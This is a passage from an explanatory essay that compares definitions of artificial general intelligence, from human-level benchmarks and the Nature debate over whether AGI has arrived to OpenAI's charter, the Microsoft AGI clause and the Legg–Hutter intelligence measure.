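The scores depend heavily on which domains count. GPT-5 would score 90% and GPT-4 45% if only the first four rows of the table counted, but 27% and 20% if only the three kinds of memory counted. Some of the weights within domains are also hard to defend. Planning is worth 1% of the total, while the quality of a system's synthetic voice is worth 3%.

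The weights don't affect the threshold, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%. They only change how far away a system seems to be. Adding or removing a domain matters more, because it changes what a system has to do to qualify. Burnell and colleagues cite the framework as an example of existing work that doesn't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacks robust comparisons with people. Their own list has separate entries for attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism, saying that their test covers social skills in several places, such as recognising emotions in faces and working out what other people believe.

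A full score is also a stricter standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, not merely someone with a college degree. An educated person who has been deaf since birth would lose most of the marks for hearing, and one who is poor at geometry would lose some for mathematics, yet both have general intelligence. If full marks are necessary for AGI, a machine could match a typical graduate and still fail.

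Using a theory of human differences to test machines raises a deeper problem. In people, a good score on one test is evidence of ability on related ones, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. Morris and colleagues had already warned that psychological tests might not be valid for computers. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring one from another. But factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that all healthy adults share equally but a machine might lack.

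Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with Burnell and colleagues about help from tools. Engineers often make up for a model's poor memory by putting a large amount of text in front of it each time, or by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system seems better for predicting whether a machine can do a job, but knowing that it relies on supplied text for memory helps explain why it fails when the job lasts several weeks.

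### The claim that AGI has already arrived

If matching people is enough, AGI may already exist. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that it did, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They wrote that the language models of the day were general across topics, tasks, languages, and kinds of input such as text and images. They also thought it especially important that the models could learn a new task from a description or a few examples.

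Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but engineers could program it for different kinds of work, which was not possible with earlier machines. The 2023 models made up court cases and got simple sums wrong, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to recognise them decades later as the first AGIs. In their view, fixing every flaw, including those that people have, would mean building a superintelligence.

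The comparison is of limited help because being programmable is close to a yes-or-no property, whereas competence comes in degrees, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say when they recommend a scorecard with many dimensions. A system could also be much better than the models of 2023 without being flawless. It could stop making mistakes that skilled adults rarely make, which is roughly what "Competent" requires, and still be far from superintelligent. Morris and colleagues, who require a level of performance as well as breadth, classify the essay's standard as "Emerging AGI".

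The claim became easier to defend as the models improved. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. The four authors, two of them philosophers, start from a common informal definition, on which a system with general intelligence "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think that no precise threshold exists, but that people can recognise clear cases without one.

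Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, as a doctor does when inferring an infection from a fever and a rash. We listen to other people talk and watch them solve problems, and we conclude that they are intelligent because this explains what we see. We don't look inside their heads to check that they understand things. Chen and colleagues say that we should judge machines the same way, and that people usually get credit for general intelligence on much weaker evidence than today's models provide.

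Writing for the University of California, Johnson describes the comment's three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test at UC San Diego in March 2025, for instance, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real humans for human. The next tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached both tiers. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they don't consider necessary for AGI because very few people have made one.

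They reject a requirement of perfection for the same reason. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, and experts make mistakes even in their own fields. Chen told Johnson that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence". A machine doesn't need to think like a human either. People can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, and nobody concludes from this that human intelligence isn't general.

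### Objections to the inference

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a well-known counterexample to the idea that intelligent behaviour guarantees intelligence. A table that lists a good reply to every possible typed message would handle any task set through a keyboard, but it would only look up answers, and nobody would call it intelligent.

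This objection succeeds against anyone who defines intelligence as behaviour, but someone who infers intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour only needs the rival explanations to be worse. A table covering every 100-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being that large. This reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

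He has a better point about background knowledge. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they know that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, people who know that engineers trained a model to produce human-like answers should be slower to draw conclusions from them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also concede that a person who passes a law exam usually has many related skills, while a model may have been tuned to that type of question. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong if they think the same evidence should always count equally for people and machines. The remedy is to use harder, less familiar tests, which a machine might still pass.

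In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we don't need to attribute intelligence to language models to explain their behaviour, because we already know that they work by using statistical methods to predict the next piece of text. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does. This seems too strict. An exact computer emulation of a human brain would fail this test even if it thought exactly as the original person did, because a known mechanism would fully account for its behaviour. Knowing what engineers trained a model to do is also different from knowing how it solves a problem. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the Nature comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

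A more damaging reply is that the models don't match people. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of another reply in Nature, say that Chen and colleagues mistake success on benchmarks for flexible competence in the real world. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models remained confident.

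Chen and colleagues say in their comment that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently, so hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently, doesn't rule out general intelligence. That is true, but a Daily Nous commenter notes that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge ends. The news experiment suggests that the models it tested were worse than people at this. A definition that only requires AGI to match humans can take account of this failure without a theory of what intelligence is, because judging how much one knows is itself a cognitive task.

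Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing about mathematics. They say that AI proofs of a few open problems posed by Paul Erdős came mainly from quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of those problems were open only because they were obscure. That criticism doesn't apply to a later result listed by Genewein and colleagues, in which OpenAI's models proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. This result provides some evidence in the tier that Chen and colleagues considered unnecessary, though it doesn't show that a model can run a household or learn a new job.

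Their economic evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because a forecast of economic effects is only indirect evidence of ability. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But Morris and colleagues leave deployment out of their definition because laws, costs or safety concerns can keep a capable system from being used.

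Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of redefining AGI, partly by making it about economically useful work instead of flexible intelligence. But Gubrud's original 1997 definition already required systems that could replace human intelligence in industrial and military operations. Gary Marcus, one of the three, has defined AGI as having resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He also co-wrote the paper with the 57% score. He disagrees with Chen and colleagues about whether today's models match people, and his argument doesn't require AGI to exceed human performance.

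### Bodies, goals and the cost of learning

Some objections are about which tasks count. Some critics say that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another Daily Nous commenter, finds this inconsistent, because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, yet accuse others of human-centred bias for including tasks that involve movement. They could fix the inconsistency by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do, but they would then be choosing a list of tasks rather than discovering what intelligence is.

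The same applies to goals. The comment concedes that current models mostly act only when a user prompts them, but compares them with the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. The oracle comparison is a good reply if the question is whether a machine is intelligent at all, but a poor one if the human reference is someone with a job, because much of that person's work is noticing what needs doing without being asked.

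Chen and colleagues also defend models that need far more data than a child does. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is right about chess, where the learning is over and only the play counts. It is less persuasive for a worker who has to keep learning, since a slow learner will perform worse every time the work changes. Learning speed then affects how a model compares with people, even if only performance counts.

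*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply to the Nature comment, treats human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so machines have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is a fair criticism of the headline question and a reason to prefer proposals that specify the tasks and the people used for comparison, even when those choices are debatable.

A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks Chen and colleagues set the bar too low. They don't require a machine to match physicists at physics and number theorists at number theory, because no person has mastered every discipline. The commenter replies that no person has a machine's memory, data or energy supply either, and would expect someone who did to perform at least as well. The commenter suggests comparing a machine with a human who uses the same energy and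 space, and likens the current comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight.

An energy limit would also have strange results. It would measure efficiency rather than capability, so a data centre that outperformed everyone at everything might still fail. But the underlying complaint is reasonable. Suppose a machine has memorised a medical library and diagnoses patients only as well as an average doctor. It has matched the doctor's results, but a doctor who had memorised the same library would probably do much better. Someone who wants AGI to reason as well as a person, and not merely to get equal results, therefore has grounds for asking it to outperform one.

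## The view that AGI must outperform humans

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This promise depends on the definition, because a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, and estimating that chance requires knowing what would count as success.

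### The four conditions in the charter

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need constant direction. Modern farm machinery is far better than people at much farm work, but a tractor usually needs a driver. The charter doesn't define how much supervision is too much, so it is unclear whether a system that closes a company's books alone and then waits for an accountant to sign them off would qualify.

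"Outperform" excludes a tie, but any lead is enough. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system must beat. The natural reading is the people who do the job for a living. Aguilera Briones adopts this reading but notes that it leaves open how good those workers are and what quality and cost the comparison assumes.

Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 40 work at desks for $80,000 a year and 60 do physical work for $30,000. A system that outperforms every desk worker but can't do physical work covers 40% of the jobs and 64% of the pay, so it is AGI only if work is measured by pay rather than by number of jobs.

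"Economically valuable work" includes physical jobs, which many definitions of AGI leave out. It is usually read as excluding unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. The category also changes as new jobs replace old ones. Some forecasters avoid this problem by asking when AI could do more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

The charter's definition would exclude a system that exactly matched the typical worker in every occupation, but include one that was slightly better than the typical worker at 51% of paid work and useless at the rest. The second system would still be far from a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires a large lead over the best people in virtually every domain of interest, paid or not. Small professions also make up little of the paid work the charter counts. Very few people earn a living from pure mathematics, so a system could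 be hopeless at it and still meet the definition, or could prove famous conjectures and be hardly any closer to meeting it.

### The argument from displacement

The best argument for requiring AGI to outperform humans is that AGI matters mainly because of its effect on people's work. A firm has no reason to replace its employees with a machine that only equals them at the same cost, because it would pay for the change and accept some risk without getting anything in return. Once the machine is better, competitors who adopt it will start taking the firm's customers, so the firm has to follow. On this view, people begin to lose their jobs when machines go from matching them to outperforming them, and a definition that requires only matching performance misses this change.

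Employers need a reason to switch to machines, but that reason can be a lower price instead of better performance. For example, suppose an agency that translates contracts spends $100 correcting each error, and can either employ a human translator or buy one of three machines.

| | Price per contract | Errors per contract | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | $500 | 1 | $100 | $600 |
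| Machine A | $50 | 1 | $100 | $150 |
| Machine B | $700 | 0 | $0 | $700 |
| Machine C | $50 | 3 | $300 | $350 |

Machine A translates exactly as well as the human translator at a tenth of the price, so the agency saves $450 per contract by switching to it. Only Machine B does better work than the translator, but the agency has no reason to buy it. If Machine A were not for sale, the agency would replace the translator with Machine C, which makes three times as many mistakes.

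A definition therefore has to say whether "outperform" includes cost. If the word refers only to the quality of the work, the definition excludes A and C, the two machines that would put the translator out of work, and the argument from displacement doesn't support it. If the word means better value for money, the argument does support the definition, but a machine can outperform people without matching the quality of their work. Some expert surveys remove the ambiguity by asking about machines that do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers.

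Quality matters more when mistakes are expensive. If each error cost $2,000, the total costs would be $2,500 for the translator, $2,050 for A, $700 for B and $6,050 for C, so the agency would buy B. The argument from displacement is therefore strongest for jobs such as surgery, where a small improvement in quality is worth a lot of money.

Work that can be done perfectly, such as preparing payslips, causes another problem. If more than half of all paid work were like that, no machine could outperform people at most paid work on quality alone. Whether a machine outperforms people can also depend on whether speed counts. Goertzel told Musser that Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, does nothing he couldn't do himself, but does it faster, so he gets more done.

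Aguilera Briones objects more generally that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap or because a firm can run many copies of it, and it can equal people in fields that have no labour market. This is a good reason not to treat the charter's definition as a measure of intelligence. The objection should not trouble someone who mainly wants to know about jobs, although in a profession where the law requires a human signature, displacement could come years after machines outperform people.

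### "Smarter than humans"

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. Such a system would only have to match the experts within each field, but it would have to exceed every human in the number of fields it mastered. This is a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, which a system could meet without equalling the top expert in anything.

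OpenAI has also given shorter definitions. In an essay on preparing for AGI, it defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In its April 2025 counterclaims against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) shortened this to AI "with the ability to outperform humans". Both look like summaries of the charter, but they omit "most" and "economically valuable", which kept the charter's standard fairly low. Someone who read only the court filing might imagine a machine that outperforms people at everything. In the essay, OpenAI distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. It describes the first AGI as one point on a continuum of intelligence and expects progress to continue beyond it.

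In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei wrote of AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he usually calls such AI "powerful AI". Taken literally, this standard is lower than it sounds. If one adult in 200 is an accountant, the median accountant is better at accounting than more than 99% of adults. A machine can therefore exceed almost all humans at specialised work by matching the median professional, which is all that Morris and colleagues require of a "Competent AGI". It would need to outperform the median practitioner only at things nearly everyone practises, such as conversation.

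*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats a stronger and fuller definition of powerful AI from an earlier essay. It describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans. The definition is also much more specific about autonomy than the charter. The system works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. Its developers could also run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

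| Source | Tasks | Humans to compare with | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | most economically valuable work | not specified | any |
| OpenAI, 2019 announcement | more fields than any one human masters | world experts | none within a field |
| OpenAI, essay on preparing for AGI | not specified ("generally") | not specified | any |
| Amodei, January 2025 | almost all things | almost all humans | any |
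| Amodei, 2026 | most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winners | any |
| Bostrom, 2014 | virtually all domains of interest | the best human minds | large |

A single copy of Amodei's system would be a borderline case for Bostrom, because it must be better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, but not necessarily much better. All the copies together would easily qualify as a superintelligence. Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Bostrom's MegaEarth, which he counted as a collective superintelligence, would have only 700,000 scientists of Einstein's calibre.

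Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI, understandably gives "powerful AI" as Anthropic's name for superintelligence, and adds that people sometimes use "superintelligence" interchangeably with "AGI". Definitions that require AGI to outperform humans probably encourage this habit, which Agüera y Arcas also complained about. "Better than humans" becomes "far better than humans at everything" when people leave out a few qualifiers, while "as good as humans" is harder to mistake for superintelligence.

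### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's definition gained legal force in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Their contract became public as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI in nearly the same words as the charter. Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reports that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when AGI had been attained. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy.

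OpenAI and Microsoft later added a profit threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 news report about a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the "outperform" wording, which remained in place.

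The extra profit condition could only make the threshold harder to reach. If a system outperformed people at every job, but competition forced OpenAI to sell it at cost, it would not have been AGI under this agreement. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the condition probably protected Microsoft from an early declaration. The two companies might still have disagreed about whether the condition was met, because the test was whether the systems *could* generate the profits.

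On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Several terms of its agreement with Microsoft still depended on AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and now include models developed after AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that these terms had not changed.

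Two months later, the companies replaced most of these terms. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both conclude that the clause is gone. Their conclusion is fair for the payments and the exclusive rights, which no longer depend on AGI. But the announcement doesn't mention the rights to research methods, so the panel may still have to decide whether AGI has been reached.

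### Why the clause was hard to apply

Aguilera Briones scores definitions of AGI on how well they would work if independent people had to judge whether a given system met them. The charter's definition gets "partial" on each of the five criteria.

Suppose that OpenAI's board had declared AGI in early 2025 and Microsoft had gone to court. The judge would have needed:

1. a test whose result both sides' experts would accept;
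2. a list of occupations, fixed before anyone saw how the system performed;
3. a rule about how much human supervision the system could have;
4. a definite standard of comparison, such as the median worker in each occupation;
5. a way to keep the threshold comparable from one year to the next as jobs changed.

The charter's wording is somewhat relevant to all five, but it isn't specific enough to decide a case. For example, OpenAI could have submitted benchmark scores, and Microsoft could have replied that a benchmark isn't a job. A trial in real workplaces would have been more convincing, but a company can't deploy a system across most of the economy to determine whether its contract has ended.

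People also change the definition when they paraphrase it. Aguilera Briones, while scoring the charter, restates its requirement as work "at or above human level", which would include a system that only matches people. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column published shortly before the April amendment, applies "most" to humans instead of work, so that systems must outperform most humans. Neither slip affects the main criticism, since the definition is vague either way. But a court might have had to choose between such readings, with billions of dollars at stake.

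The columnist puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so a finding of AGI would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. The companies' leaders also disagreed in public about what AGI would look like. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thought a better benchmark would be 10% growth in the world economy, which might be decades away.

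Besides the five scores, Aguilera Briones asks who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise the wording. In 2019 OpenAI had supplied the definition, stood to gain from a declaration, and had the power to make one. The expert panel improved on this by ending OpenAI's sole power to decide. But the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, so the experts would have faced much the same problems as a judge.

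Other industries have solved this problem by choosing events that are easy to observe. The Reuters columnist gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bond covered. Payouts on many such bonds now depend on a measurement such as the wind speed at a named location. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether a regulator approves a drug by a certain date.

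A bond that depends on wind speed may pay out after a storm that did very little damage. The parties accept this because they can all check the wind speed. With the $100 billion test, the companies similarly tied AGI to something easier to measure than general ability. The April amendment is simpler still because it relies on a date, which doesn't require an expert panel to verify.

### AGI in OpenAI's later contracts and principles

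AGI may still have legal force in another agreement. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relays a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* describes filings under which a "Mandatory Funding Event" would require Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days. The public version blacks out the event's definition, so outsiders can't tell whether it refers to AGI, or how it defines AGI if it does.

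OpenAI's public statements have become less definite too. In *Our principles*, published the day before the Microsoft amendment, Altman (2026) gives the company's mission as ensuring "that AGI benefits all of humanity". The charter's statement of the same mission includes a definition of AGI, which Altman leaves out. He also warns against a future in which a few companies control "superintelligence", and says OpenAI wants to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible.

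Altman defines none of the three terms. They could all refer to one technology, or to systems as different as a slightly better office worker and a mind far beyond any human's. His examples elsewhere don't make clear which he means. According to the Reuters columnist, he illustrates superintelligence with a system that would do a better job than a human as president of the United States. That is a very demanding job, but the charter also defines AGI in terms of outperforming a person at a job.

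## The view that human performance is the wrong measure

Whether AGI must match human performance or exceed it, the standard is still human. Some researchers object to this standard because they think human intelligence isn't general, or because "human level" has no fixed meaning. Others care less about what a machine can do than about how much it changes the world.

### Whether people are general

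Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution prepared people to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Programmers can now fairly easily write software that plays far better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it as a species.

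Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act intelligently in every situation a computer could simulate, while a general one could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis and Musk think the human brain can do the latter. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can do neither, because their time, memory and attention are finite and are enough for only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

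That may be so, but "general" rarely means "everything". A general hospital, for example, sends some patients elsewhere. Carlsen's defeats also concern his level of performance, not his generality. Someone who can learn chess, law and plumbing to a decent standard has a wide range even if a machine is better at all three. Chen and colleagues assumed in their *Nature* comment that humans have general intelligence, which seems a fair use of "general".

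Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They judge a system by what it can learn and how fast, rather than by what it can already do. Suppose two systems that know nothing about Portuguese contract law start to study it, and one reaches a specialist's level in a day and the other in a month. They would score the same on a test at the end of the month, but the first would have learned much faster, which would matter to a law firm whose work keeps changing.

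The proposal still measures AI against humans. An SAI must be able to exceed humans at *any* task they can do, which is a stricter threshold than exceeding them at "most economically valuable work", as in OpenAI's charter. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify which humans an SAI must exceed. They also limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility", a word they leave for others to define.

Learning speed is hard to measure because the result depends on what the system starts with. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a more competent version of OpenAI's o3 model that, when asked to play chess, would download a chess engine and run it. By a simple measure of speed, it would have learned superhuman chess in seconds. Goldfeder and colleagues' one-line metric mentions only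 speed, but the definition of intelligence they consider closest to their own, published by François Chollet in 2019, deals with such cases by allowing for a system's prior knowledge and experience.

They also fault OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But testing whether a system can quickly learn *any* task also requires a list, or at least a fair sample. They separately argue for building specialists. They say a system with limited resources will predict protein structures better if it doesn't also have to fold laundry, though they accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Someone could follow this advice whatever "AGI" means.

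### Which people, which tasks, which budget

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar objects to "human-level" because it leaves the tasks and resources open, and because people differ in education, culture, experience and access to tools, so there is no single human performance to compare a machine with. Majumdar adds that even a representative person's competence depends heavily on the kind of task. For example, people fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine.

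Majumdar replaces the phrase with a formula, AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), meaning "agent *A* is an AGI relative to *T*, *μ*, *Π* and *B*". *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* is how often each task comes up, *Π* is the way of scoring performance, and *B* is a budget of computing power, memory, data, time and tool use. To qualify, an agent must meet nine conditions, including succeeding on a large enough share of tasks, doing better on new tasks because of earlier ones, and accurately judging how likely it is to succeed.

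The frequency of tasks, *μ*, can alone determine whether a system is good enough. The imaginary accounting system described at the start did at least as well as the median accountant on 85 of 100 tasks. If the other 15 tasks make up only 2% of the work at one firm, the system succeeds 98% of the time there. If they make up 40% of the work at another, it succeeds 60% of the time. With a pass mark of 90%, the system is good enough at the first firm but not at the second, even though it compares with accountants in the same way at both.

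Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates 10% failures and a system fails 3% of the time. If 5% of its work switches from tasks it can do to tasks it can't, it fails 8% of the time and still qualifies. Only a system that barely qualifies is fragile in the way Majumdar describes.

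Another of the paper's theorems is that no computer program could examine any agent's code and always decide correctly whether the agent is an AGI. The same is true of many properties that engineers test for every day without reaching certainty, such as whether a program will ever crash. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would usually give a system's success rate to within about three percentage points. But the examiners would have to agree on which mix of tasks to sample from, so the point about *μ* still holds.

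Majumdar concludes that a claim such as "AGI will arrive by 2030" has no formal meaning unless the speaker specifies the tasks and the scoring. That standard is too strict for ordinary language. "Tall" has no exact cutoff, but a two-metre man is clearly tall. Likewise, on any sensible mix of tasks, a pocket calculator falls short of human level, and a machine that did every job as well as the people now doing it would reach it. "Human level" is too vague for a system that is good at some tasks and bad at others, because the answer then depends on the mix. It is also too vague when money depends on the exact boundary, as OpenAI and Microsoft found.

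### The Legg–Hutter score

One way to settle the mix of tasks is to include every task that a computer could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this to turn their verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- *π* (pi) is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in the light of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
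- *μ* (mu) here means an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".
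- 2 to the power of −*K*(*μ*) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- *Υ* (upsilon) is the score. The large sigma means "add up over every environment in *E*".

Two toy environments from the paper illustrate the effect of the weights. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each turn and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Suppose the shortest programs for them are 10 and 13 bits long (real ones would probably be longer), and that the rewards are scaled so that perfect play earns 1 in each. An agent that always rests at the bottom of the slide then earns about 0.2.

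| Agent | Up–down game (weight 1/1,024) | Slide (weight 1/8,192) | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers its last move but never plans ahead | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.00100 |
| Plans ahead but can't remember its last move | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.00061 |

The planner has the higher unweighted total, but the agent with a memory scores higher once the weights apply, because the up–down game counts eight times as much as the slide. Chess takes far more bits to describe than either game, so even brilliant play adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue, which could only play chess, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

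They favour simple environments because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects weighting them by simplicity.

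Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and *K* is uncomputable. Proving that a 13-bit program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A practical test therefore has to approximate it, for example by testing the agent on many randomly generated environments.

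The scale has no natural mark for human level either. *Υ* is an absolute measure whose formula doesn't refer to people, whereas an IQ score compares a person with other people. The theoretical maximum is the score of AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent. A typical adult would score somewhere below that, but nobody knows where. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to predict how they would do in others because the brain is specialised for information from human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Genewein and colleagues borrow the idea of a continuum to separate AGI from ASI, but they don't calculate where either falls on it.

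The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. If the machine has the rules of chess built in, so that a one-bit program can describe the game, chess has a weight of one half and Deep Blue counts as highly intelligent. In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter found that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine.

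The score also barely reflects how well an agent does the tasks people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. A description of the task of running a hospital would be far longer than that on any ordinary reference machine, so an agent's performance at it would hardly affect the score.

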